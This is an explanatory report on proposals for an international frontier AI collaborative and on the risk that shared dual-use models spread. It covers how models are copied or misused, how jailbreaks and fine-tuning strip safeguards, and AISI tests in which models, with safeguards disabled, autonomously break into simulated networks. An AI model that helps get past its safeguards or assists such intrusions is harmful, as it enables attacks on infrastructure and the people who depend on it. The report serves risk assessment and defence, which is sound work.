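# The Risk of Spreading Dual-Use AI Through an International Frontier AI Collaborative

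## What an international frontier AI collaborative is, and how sharing can spread danger

An international frontier AI collaborative is a proposed organisation that would develop or acquire the most capable AI systems and give a coalition of countries access to them. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A handful of companies build them, almost all in the United States and China, and other countries use them on terms set by those companies and their governments. A collaborative would give its members a stronger right to use the technology. It would also put powerful systems within reach of many more people and institutions, which is risky because these models are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or help an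 intruder exploit them. Researchers call the spread of a capability to more actors diffusion, whether or not it is intended, and they call it proliferation when the capability is dangerous.

### The proposal and its two aims

The proposal under this name dates from July 2023, when *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, described four bodies that governments might set up. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, a Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, an AI Safety Project would do technical research, and a Frontier AI Collaborative would provide access to the technology. Only the Collaborative would exist mainly to distribute it. Others had called for something similar earlier, including the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2021.

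Because frontier development costs so much, Ho and colleagues expected a partnership of governments and industry, which might contract for access with companies that already have the models. They cite two kinds of precedent. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, funds innovation and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies on behalf of low-income countries, supplying vaccines that almost anyone can safely have. The other precedents are nuclear and concern custody. The International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank holds a reserve of reactor fuel, and the Atomic Development Authority proposed in the 1946 Baruch Plan would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control.

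The mixture reflects two aims. One is to spread benefits to societies that AI companies serve badly. A company's systems may not fit local values, languages or conditions, and its prices may be too high. It may also protect its secrets by refusing the deep model access that some socially useful applications need. A Collaborative could pool money from member states and development programmes, commission better-suited systems, price them fairly, and pay for the education and infrastructure people need to use them. That last expense may be the largest, since Ho and colleagues concede that the obstacles "run much deeper than access alone".

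The other aim, which they describe as more speculative, is to put powerful AI under the control of a broad and legitimate coalition. The coalition could then offer access as a reward to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A technologically strong neutral coalition could also make an AI race less destabilising, since falling behind a rival would matter less. The Collaborative could also use its systems defensively, to repair flaws in critical infrastructure, counter disinformation, check compliance with AI rules, and give experts a head start on the threats that other systems will soon pose.

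The Collaborative's aims differ in how much they require it to have its own frontier model. In a table that matches functions to goals, Ho and colleagues mark distributing AI as a "yes" for spreading benefits and developing frontier AI as a "maybe". They mark both functions as a "maybe" for managing geopolitical risk.

### Weights, hosted access and safeguards

The danger of sharing a frontier AI model depends on what the recipient gets. The model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights. To train it, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through it on thousands of specialised chips, gradually adjusting the weights until the outputs are good. Training is expensive, but copying the weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and the chips to run it can use the model without its developer and train it further for other purposes. An open-weight model is one whose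 weights anyone can download.

Under hosted access, the file stays on the operator's computers. A user sends a request over a network, and the operator's machines run the model and send back only the output. Programmers usually connect through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The operator can keep records, limit how much anyone uses, close an account or withdraw the model.

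Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse such requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. None of these measures is fully reliable, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Filters and monitoring run on the operator's machines, so they don't apply to someone with a private copy of the weights. That person can often remove the trained refusals too, with some further training.

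### The dilemma

Ho and colleagues write that the Collaborative has to widen access a great deal to spread benefits, and give a broad coalition cutting-edge technology to achieve shared control. They warn that either may be hard to do without spreading dangerous technology around the world if the most powerful systems are "general purpose, dual-use, and proliferate easily".

Each of the three conditions matters to the argument. A model that could only recognise crop diseases would be safe to share with anyone. So would a general model if developers could cleanly remove its dangerous abilities. If nobody could copy a dangerous model, it would at least stay where its operator could watch each use. The conditions hold to varying degrees, and a designer can weaken any of them by choosing narrower systems, strengthening safeguards or making copying harder.

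Shared control is the harder aim because the protective system is itself dangerous if stolen. To secure the software of its members' power grids, for example, the Collaborative would need a model that finds flaws at least as well as an attacker's model would. Such a model would ordinarily produce a list of ways to break into power grids. A thief would need only one unrepaired flaw from that list, so the defenders would have to repair them all. Ho and colleagues expect developers to build such protective systems from highly capable general-purpose models, so they see an exceptional risk of misuse in the systems and in their source code and algorithms.

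A collaborative can often spread benefits with an older or weaker model, but sharing control with one is harder. If its model trails the field, the coalition offers little reward for good behaviour, is a weak counterweight in a race, and gives its experts no head start. Shared control also calls for a broad membership, and each new member brings more users and staff, and perhaps another site that holds the weights.

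Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. The estimates are based on work in computer vision and on chip prices, so the exact rate may not hold for other models. If costs fall at anything like this speed, dangerous capabilities will reach many actors whether or not a Collaborative exists. That is the best reason to want a protective system early. It is also why an early theft would do so much harm, since the thief would get those capabilities years before everyone else.

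Ho and colleagues propose mostly institutional remedies. The Collaborative should have a clear mandate and purpose. Its members should understand the risks of present and future models well enough to accept the consequences, including limits on distribution and on the movement of weights, even where those limits reduce the benefits of membership. It may have to exclude states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or make participation in a governance regime a condition of membership.

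The membership rules are in tension with the aim of legitimate shared control. Excluding distrusted states makes the coalition safer but less broad, and may give those states more reason to build or steal their own system. Tying membership to a governance regime avoids naming enemies, but it works only if access is worth the concessions, so the Collaborative must again offer something close to the frontier.

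Ho and colleagues suggest more practical measures for the AI Safety Project, where outside researchers would need the same sensitive access. These include separating information into compartments, structuring access to the models, and designing internal review so that other scientists can still scrutinise the results. People who develop tests of a model's behaviour can work through an API, while those who study its inner workings need the weights, though perhaps not those of the newest model. A Collaborative could likewise set levels of access by what a task requires instead of by a member's rank.

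Ho and colleagues thought a Collaborative might well be a viable way to spread benefits, but questioned whether it could compete with other development initiatives. They called its viability for shared control unclear, because it depends on balancing the need for technology strong enough to improve international stability against the need to manage the proliferation of dangerous systems. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023), a summary for Google DeepMind, likewise describes "a difficult tension to manage" between sharing benefits and preventing proliferation.

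Some rival proposals avoid the dilemma by restricting who may build powerful models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several in which only a single international institution could develop models above a certain threshold, usually measured in FLOP, the arithmetic operations used in training. The threshold is 10²³ FLOP for a proposed Joint AI Safety Laboratory and 10²⁴ for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Both are well below 10²⁵, the level at which the EU's AI Act places a model in its "systemic risk" class. An exclusive laboratory requires a ban on anyone else building such models, and the leading AI powers would have to accept that ban. The Collaborative proposed by Ho and colleagues needs no ban, so it would have to operate alongside competitors, including some who would be willing to copy its models.

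### Four routes of diffusion

Ho and colleagues mention three ways that someone with access to a model can copy it: cloning it through its outputs, taking the weights, or learning enough about how the developer built it to build another. A user can also cause harm without copying the model.

Someone who misuses the system may be authorized to use it. Ho and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration by Urbina and colleagues, who designed drugs with an AI system that normally avoided toxic molecules. When they reversed that preference, the system generated some 40,000 candidate molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers were legitimate users of their own tool and published the result as a warning. In a Collaborative, the misuse might come from a ministry, a company, a student with a university login, or someone who stole that login. Safeguards are the main protection,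 and they have to distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary scientific requests that look much the same. Under hosted access, the operator can still close a misused account.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. Ho and colleagues cite Alpaca, which Stanford researchers released in March 2023. The team collected 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model and used them to train a small model from Meta, for less than $600. Alpaca was far from a full copy, but it followed instructions much as the OpenAI model did. A developer who imitates a model this way has the new model's weights and can run it without the original operator's filters and monitoring. The more users a Collaborative serves, the harder it is to identify one who is collecting answers for training.

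Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. A leak by an insider has the same effect as a break-in, and the copies cannot be recalled. Weights can leak easily. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of LLaMA, the model Alpaca was built on, to researchers whose applications it had approved, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Every custodian, meaning an organisation or site that physically holds a copy of the weights, is one more place from which they can be stolen or leaked.

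Staff can take know-how with them when they leave, both in their heads and in documents. If they know a model's architecture, its training process and which experiments failed, they can spare a rival much of the work of starting from nothing. Nuclear history has a close parallel. Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations, began as a joint venture of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. In the 1970s the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the venture. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, without needing to take any centrifuges, and the designs served the country's weapons programme. A Collaborative that trains its own models would face this problem in full, because its members will want their own scientists on the staff, and those scientists will eventually go home. If it only buys hosted access, it has much less know-how to lose.

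### What exists at the end of 2026

No international body shares a frontier model of its own at the end of 2026. The nearest plan is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched on 2 December. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will be an open, non-profit research laboratory with more than €1 billion to start. Private partners, including Schwarz Digits and AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to provide 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI, which is equivalent to running about 11,400 of them day and night. For comparison, the EU is seeking bids for seven AI "gigafactories", each of which should have at least 100,000 chips, according to McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI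 gigafactories* (2026).

EFAI has no model yet. The laboratory should begin operations in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative* discussed what looks like an earlier version of the same plan, with a launch date in the first quarter of 2026. EFAI's founders mean to go beyond large language models, the type behind today's leading systems, and develop the next generation of AI instead of trying to catch up with the current one. SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, is taking the same approach at national level with its Next Frontier AI programme. EFAI's commitment to open science suits a laboratory that has nothing dangerous to share. If its approach succeeds, that commitment will spread the know-how by design, and the founders will have to decide how much they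 can still share safely.

Other efforts are closer to the aim of spreading benefits. ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* describes a group of universities and companies that is building fully open models in 35 languages. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, already works much like a small Collaborative. Taylor and Tan's *Public AI is the new multilateralism* explains that it gives people around the world web access to Apertus, a Swiss model, and to other open-source models. It adds little to the risk, because its users could download those models anyway. It is also well behind the frontier. Taylor and Tan measured the gap against GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, two 2025 models that newer ones have since overtaken.

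Projects with frontier ambitions are at an early stage. In February, the European Commission opened a competition that will fund one project to train a frontier model (*Turning strategy into action*, 2026). A June press release, *AI Alliance Advances Project Tapestry* (2026), announced that India's BharatGen would join a coalition of organisations with the same goal. Others have only been proposed. The Paris Peace Forum produced a blueprint for a multinational partnership in 2025, Haydn Belfield has proposed a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, and researchers propose a consortium modelled on CERN and Airbus in the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*.

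Governments have lately moved faster on the other institutions that Ho and colleagues described. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of a new international oversight body. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). A United Nations scientific panel now does some of the work of the Commission that Ho and colleagues proposed. In November, five European countries agreed on a centre that will share best practices and anticipate advances in AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense center*). None of these bodies would give its members a model.

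Commentators disagree about whether a coalition outside the United States and China could reach the frontier. The Paris Peace Forum puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5, but argues that mid-sized powers could still build competitive models if they pooled their resources. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, draws the opposite conclusion from "years of failure to even get close to the frontier". *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a LessWrong post, predicts that a new public laboratory would stay two to three generations behind unless the leaders paused. The record so far favours the sceptics, though no coalition has yet pooled resources on the scale the optimists have in mind.

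For now, a Collaborative that wanted a frontier model would have to contract for access with a company that has one. Others would then decide much of the Collaborative's design. The company would choose whether members got hosted access or the model's weights, and its host state (the country whose law governs the developer or the site where the model runs) could order it to stop providing either. The Oxford researchers warn that this dependence extends to machines on a member's own soil, since servers in British data centres could become unusable if foreign cloud providers or their governments restricted access.

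## Deciding which benefits need frontier models

A Collaborative should accept the dependence and the risks that come with a frontier model only for benefits that require one. Its designers should first list the benefits that members want and determine what each one requires. Some require the newest model, others can be achieved with an older model, and some depend mainly on things like internet connections or trained nurses.

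Whether a benefit needs a frontier model matters for safety because older capabilities are already publicly available. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only months. When an open-weight model is good enough to provide a benefit, the Collaborative can give that model to everyone with almost no added risk.

### Four benefits compared

| Benefit | Model it needs | What else it needs | Danger from sharing the model |
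|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice in a small language | An older one, trained further on the language | Text and recordings in the language; clinics that can treat people | Low |
| Tutoring | An older one | Devices, trained teachers, lessons that fit the curriculum | Very low |
| Drug discovery | Specialised tools, and for some work the newest general model | Laboratories, clinical trials, factories | Moderate to high |
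| Finding flaws in infrastructure software | The newest | Engineers who can install the repairs | Very high |

Suppose a health ministry wants a telephone service that answers questions about fevers and pregnancy in a language with two million speakers. Older models have already learned most of the medicine, which is in standard textbooks. The language is harder, because models learn languages mainly from text and small languages have little of it online. General progress has helped speakers of larger languages. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that accuracy in Japanese on a broad test of knowledge rose from about 50 per cent with GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 80 per cent with GPT-4o, while the gap with English shrank from 20 points to 9. But Japanese has a vast written record. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that countries where the main languages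 have little digital text, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access.

A newer model may therefore serve the ministry better at first. Over time, the ministry would probably gain more by paying people to record and transcribe the language, then training an older model on that data. Companies have little commercial reason to do this work. The service would be of little use to someone planning an attack, but it could still hurt people by giving wrong advice, so doctors would have to test it.

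Tutoring needs an even less capable model. A model from a year or two ago can explain fractions, and school arithmetic doesn't change. The harder work is fitting lessons to the national curriculum, getting devices to pupils and measuring whether they learn more. A Collaborative could give every education ministry the weights of a model that is already public.

Drug discovery can use both specialised systems and general frontier models. Some of the most useful systems are specialised, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and can't hold a conversation or write software. A general frontier model can do other parts of the work, like reading the literature, planning experiments and analysing the results, and a newer model may save researchers a good deal of time on these tasks. Laboratory work and clinical trials would still take years. The danger is greater because knowledge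 of how molecules affect the body can also be used to make poisons. Even a specialised system can be dangerous, as Urbina and colleagues showed when theirs designed the nerve agent VX. But the users are laboratories that a Collaborative can identify and check, and it could share the resulting medicines more widely than the model.

Finding flaws in power grid software calls for the newest model because defenders have to keep up with attackers. Attackers could also use the model's output, but only the software's makers, the operators' security teams and perhaps a national cybersecurity agency need access to the model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing similarly gives selected organisations a powerful model for securing software. A Collaborative could go further by running the model itself and sending members only the flaws it found in their systems and the proposed repairs. Members would have to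 trust the Collaborative with their source code, and some would refuse.

In these cases, the benefits that must reach the most people depend least on frontier models. Millions of patients and pupils could use an older model, while only a small number of specialists would get the newest. Spreading these benefits therefore conflicts less with preventing proliferation than Ho and colleagues feared, though sharing control still conflicts with it.

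### The case for broad access

A weakness of listing benefits is that officials must guess in advance which uses will matter. People discovered most uses of the internet after they were connected to it. A general-purpose model may likewise be most valuable in a trade or office no planner thought of, which is a reason to give many people access to a good one.

Fairness is another argument for sharing AI's benefits. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty and that only 17 per cent of the targets behind the UN's Sustainable Development Goals are on track for 2030. AI could help by raising productivity and improving services. But if left to the market, the gains may go mainly to rich countries, and to owners of capital more than to workers. Economists disagree about how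 large the gains will be. If the gains are modest, unequal access does poor countries little harm, but if AI can cheaply replace much human labour, late access could leave them far behind. Dennis and colleagues add two political motives. Countries want some say over a technology their public services will depend on, and the leading states can use access to win partners for safety rules or for their own foreign policy.

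*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) makes the most developed argument for giving a coalition its own frontier model. It focuses on "bridge powers", countries with significant talent, data and computing power that are too small to sustain frontier development alone. The paper argues that without a frontier model, such a country must choose between dependency and weakness.

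A country that adopts American or Chinese AI systems becomes dependent on them. The supplier's government could then copy sensitive data, threaten to cut off the service, keep the newest capabilities at home or demand worse terms of trade. The developer's values would also shape every application built on the model. Government services are especially exposed because citizens can't opt out of their tax office the way a firm can change suppliers. If the country instead limits its use of foreign systems, it becomes weak as others pull ahead in productivity, science and military power. Abecassis and colleagues expect the gap to widen as AI speeds up AI research itself.

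Events in 2026 made the fear of dependency more concrete. Nolan (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on U.S. AI policy* that the Trump administration had restricted access to two of the most advanced models, and that even the laboratories building them had to guess at its policy. But the choice between dependency and weakness is less stark than Abecassis and colleagues make it. A country can buy from several suppliers, design its services to switch between them, and keep an open-weight model in reserve. If it were cut off, its services would get worse but keep running.

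Abecassis and colleagues anticipate the point about open-weight models. They accept that such models may be adequate for many commercial uses, but give several reasons why they can't replace a frontier programme:

- Licences can restrict use. Meta's licence for Llama, for example, rules out most military applications. This is a weak objection to open-weight models in general, since some developers, including DeepSeek, have released weights under licences that allow almost anything.
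- Governments may stop the releases. Some closed models have already reached capabilities that led their developers to guard the weights more closely. As open-weight models approach the same level, security agencies will press developers to withhold them, much as governments once restricted exports of nuclear technology and cryptography.
- Frontier AI may tend towards monopoly, because training a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little. Abecassis and colleagues cite the $500 billion Stargate project and Amazon's $8 billion stake in Anthropic. Those sums show what investors expect, which may not be what happens.
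- Following is expensive too. The leaders earn the early profits and reinvest them, while a follower's whole economy works with inferior tools and its government keeps paying to catch up.

For a country that relies on open-weight models, the most serious prospect is that governments might stop their release. That depends on China as well as the United States, since Chinese developers supply many of these models. A halt would also create a problem for the partnership, because a model too dangerous for Meta or DeepSeek to publish is too dangerous for a coalition to share freely. Yet hosted access from another country would leave a government dependent, since someone abroad could still switch it off. A government that takes this dependency seriously will want a copy of the weights on its own soil, where a thief or a disloyal employee could take them.

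In a note near the end of their memo, Abecassis and colleagues observe that a single state faces few internal obstacles to restricting access for its own advantage. In a partnership, members' different strategic interests make "blanket withholding harder to sustain". They count this as a benefit, which it is for tutoring or medicine. But the same differences could prevent the partnership from withholding a capability that is too dangerous to share.

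### Whether a partnership could reach the frontier

The case for pooling resources starts with training, which costs the same however many people later use the model, so several countries can split the bill. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

That cost is rising fast. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the leading training run cost about $480 million in 2025, including hardware and electricity but not salaries. They multiply by 2.4 each year, the historical growth rate, which gives $1.1 billion for 2026 and $6.6 billion for 2028. For the largest computing cluster, they start at $3 billion and multiply by 1.9 each year, which gives $5.7 billion for 2026 and $20.6 billion for 2028. These figures cover only one run and one cluster, and a leading company may undertake several of each in a year. The estimates may also be too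 low, since Abecassis and colleagues mention that Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

The partners would start far behind. In October 2025, the United States had computing power equal to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and China had the equivalent of 231,000, according to the Epoch AI data that Abecassis and colleagues use. The other six G7 members had the equivalent of 79,000 combined, about a fourteenth of the American total.

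European plans in 2026 don't close that gap. EFAI will start with €1 billion, roughly what a single leading training run costs at the 2026 estimate, which leaves little for staff, failed experiments or the next model. It has been promised less than half the computing time that the 24,000 chips in Jupiter, a German public supercomputer, could supply. By comparison, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned early in 2026 to spend a combined total of roughly $650 billion on capital projects that year, much of it for AI.

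The seven planned gigafactories are more promising. Together they would bring at least 700,000 chips, leaving many available even if commercial customers used most of them. But Abecassis and colleagues expected five of these sites to be delivering by 2027, and the EU was still seeking bids in late 2026.

They don't claim that the partners must match American spending. They point out that DeepSeek and Mistral came close to frontier performance for less money, and a partnership could bet on new methods, as EFAI intends to. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. The count includes people born in those countries who now work for American companies, so it shows how many researchers a partnership might try to recruit, not how many would come.

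On this evidence, a well-funded partnership could plausibly produce a model some months behind the leaders. Reaching the frontier and staying there would take many times what governments have committed, or a breakthrough in method. Even a partnership that succeeded would in practice still depend on American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. They make a sounder fallback argument that a partnership that never reached the frontier would still train researchers, assemble good data and leave its members better able to use AI.

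### What limits the benefits besides the model

AI usage figures suggest that access to models is often not the main obstacle. Microsoft uses data from its own products, adjusted for differences between countries, to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in each quarter. In the first quarter of 2026 the United Arab Emirates led with 70.1 per cent, followed by Singapore with 63.4 per cent. France had 47.8 per cent and Britain 42.2 per cent. The United States, where most of the frontier companies are based, came 21st with 31.3 per cent.

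A country can evidently use AI heavily without making the best models. But heavy use doesn't give it control over those models, and a country like France, where nearly half of working-age people use AI products, has more to lose if its access is cut off.

The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries is widening. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of working-age people using AI rose from 22.9 to 27.5 per cent in the Global North and from 13.1 to 15.4 per cent in the Global South. By the second quarter of 2026, the figures were 28.8 and 16.2 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's next release.

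Microsoft attributes much of the difference to basic conditions. About 66 per cent of people in the South use the internet, compared with 90 per cent in the North, and 48 per cent of the South's internet users have basic digital skills, compared with 70 per cent of the North's. Dividing AI use by internet use gives a rough estimate of use among people who are online, about 23 per cent in the South and 31 per cent in the North. This reduces the gap from 12 points to about 7. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as skills, income and language. A better model might help with language, and use in Japan and South Korea did rise as models improved in their languages, but it would not help people without an internet connection.

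World Bank economists have come to a similar view, writing in *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, an October 2026 summary of the bank's regional reports, that "technology itself is no longer the biggest bottleneck." Sub-Saharan Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 0.6 per cent of its data-centre capacity, and only 5 per cent of those centres are ready for AI. About 900 million people there are offline. In India, about 23 per cent of formal firms report using AI, compared with 43 per cent in the United States. Unreliable electricity, slow broadband and gaps in adult literacy hold Indian firms back.

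The World Bank advises adapting existing systems to local languages, data and industries. Its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends "small AI", low-cost tools that can work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. Examples include faster medical screening, better weather forecasts for farmers and help for teachers preparing lessons. The report also warns that importing tools isn't enough, and recommends that national systems work with several providers so that countries don't depend on one.

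This advice and the case for a frontier partnership concern different countries. Abecassis and colleagues write mainly for fairly rich states whose people already use AI and whose governments fear losing it. The World Bank writes for countries where many people can't yet use it. A Collaborative with both kinds of member will have to decide how much of its money to spend on training models and how much on electricity, broadband and schools.

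### Buying access in advance

Where members do need a company's model, they could buy it by adapting a method Gavi uses for vaccines. Drug companies once had little reason to build factories for vaccines that mainly poor countries needed, because they expected low prices and uncertain orders. Ho and colleagues point to Gavi's remedy, the advance market commitment, in which donors promise to subsidise a product before manufacturers can supply it in quantity.

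Donors gave $1.5 billion to the commitment for pneumococcal vaccines, which began in 2009. Each manufacturer that joined agreed to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return it received a share of the fund as a top-up on its early sales, which raised its revenue on the first doses to about $7 each. The top-up helped to pay for factories, and the price cap protected buyers once the subsidy ran out. Manufacturers received money from the fund only if they delivered a vaccine that met the specification and that countries wanted. Gavi has also bought ahead for emergencies. In 2016 it paid Merck $5 million towards an Ebola vaccine that no regulator had yet licensed, on condition that the company apply for a licence and keep 300,000 doses ready.

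A Collaborative could make a similar promise for AI, such as committing to buy 100 million health consultations a year, at a fixed price, from any developer whose system passes an independent test in each of twenty languages. The developer would choose which model to use. If an older model passed the test at lower cost, it would win the contract, and the Collaborative would avoid paying for or spreading frontier capability unnecessarily.

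A country that has received vaccine doses keeps them if the supplier's government changes its policy, but it can lose hosted access to a model the same day. Governments can also block vaccines before they ship, as India did in 2021 when, during its own epidemic, it held back COVID-19 doses that an Indian manufacturer had contracted to supply to COVAX, the global scheme that Gavi helped to run. A ten-year contract also suits a vaccine better than a model that may be obsolete in a year, so the Collaborative would do better to buy a level of performance and keep the right to change suppliers.

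### Sharing benefits without sharing models

Members can receive some benefits without new access to a model. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing access to AI systems, sharing the resources that go into them, and sharing the money they earn.

The resources include data, computing power, skilled people and knowledge of training methods, and they differ in risk. A collection of recordings in Hausa or Quechua helps local developers and poses no threat. Computing power can run a hospital's records system or train a dangerous model, so the provider would need to know how the recipient uses it. Detailed knowledge of how to train a frontier model may be as sensitive as the model's weights.

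Sharing the money made from AI does not directly spread dangerous capabilities. Governments could pass on part of the tax they collect from AI companies, or the companies could give a share of their profits or equity to a global development fund. The recipients could then use the money to address whatever holds them back most, even if it has nothing to do with AI. But getting governments or companies to agree to pay is politically difficult, and the sums will be large only if AI turns out to be very profitable.

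Dennis and colleagues raise several objections to benefit sharing in general. The effort may be redundant if markets spread AI quickly anyway. Microsoft's figures support this in part, since use in the Global South has grown without any Collaborative, though more slowly than in the North. States and companies may have too little interest in sharing for a scheme to work, and strategic rivalry may limit what they offer. Sharing can also increase risks by widening access to dangerous systems. A powerful donor could also use the benefits to pressure countries that rely on them.

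None of these objections justifies delaying the safest measures. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with digital infrastructure and with applications for development goals, while governments negotiate anything more ambitious. These measures won't satisfy a government that mainly fears dependency, because cables and a share of the profits can't keep a foreign service running after its supplier withdraws it. That government needs a model it can run itself, though an open-weight model would be enough for many services.

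## Assessing and reducing what a shared model could help someone do

A Collaborative has to estimate a model's uplift before giving the model to any government. Uplift is how much better someone does a harmful task with the model than with the other tools they have. A detailed answer about viruses gives no uplift if the same answer is in a library textbook.

Researchers often express uplift as a ratio. If 10 per cent of people complete a task with the internet alone and 15 per cent complete it with the internet and the model, the uplift is 1.5-fold. Both percentages depend on who is trying and what other tools they have, so an uplift figure applies only to a particular group at a particular time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw just before then would have given an attacker something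 no other tool could provide, but finding it today gives the attacker nothing because every security scanner already detects it. A Collaborative should therefore compare its model with the best open-weight models as well as with search engines and textbooks.

### Knowledge tests and expert red-teaming

The cheapest way to look for dangerous abilities is to test the model with questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers practical problems in virus laboratories. Evaluators can repeat such a test on every new version of a model, and a very low score is fairly good evidence that the model would be little help.

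High scores are harder to interpret. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading models already outscore experts on tests of planning and troubleshooting experiments. But experts write the questions in technical language, and a beginner might not know what to ask or might miss a wrong answer. A written exam also can't measure skill with laboratory equipment.

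In expert red-teaming, specialists spend days or weeks trying to get a model to do harmful work, then judge how useful the results would be. They can discover dangers that no exam writer thought of. Anthropic also invites outside security researchers to report jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for disclosing security flaws. A red team's failure is weak evidence that a model is safe, since a more skilled or patient team might succeed. When a red team does succeed, the result can overstate how much the model would help a non-expert, because the specialists may have supplied some of the skill themselves. For this reason, Anthropic gives a jailbreak a lower rating if the model mixes good outputs with bad ones and only an expert could tell them apart.

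A Collaborative would have an extra problem assessing weapons risks, because some of the people best able to judge a model's answers work with state secrets, and their governments may not let them explain their conclusions to other members.

### Simulated cyberattacks

Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability more realistically by building a computer network for it to attack. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

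In each of AISI's shorter tests, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, managed tasks of about 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete at this success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that the tests could barely measure their ability. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, though there were only six of these, and AISI had capped the amount of text each model could process.

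The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack through many steps without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Zero Energy, the hardest range, has stronger security controls and no attack route planted by AISI.

| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
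|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

No model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two models could reliably break into a much better-protected network. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), so an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

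Real networks would be harder to attack in some respects. Nobody was defending Zero Energy during the attacks, while a real company's security staff might notice an intruder and shut it out. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results describe what someone could do after getting past those safeguards, or with a stolen copy of the weights.

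Safeguards also complicate comparisons between models. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it well behind the leading American models. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also tried K3 on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code it chose, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. But the evaluators had to disable the American models' safeguards to get these results, while K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. K3 may therefore help a user who can't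 get past safeguards more than the stronger models would.

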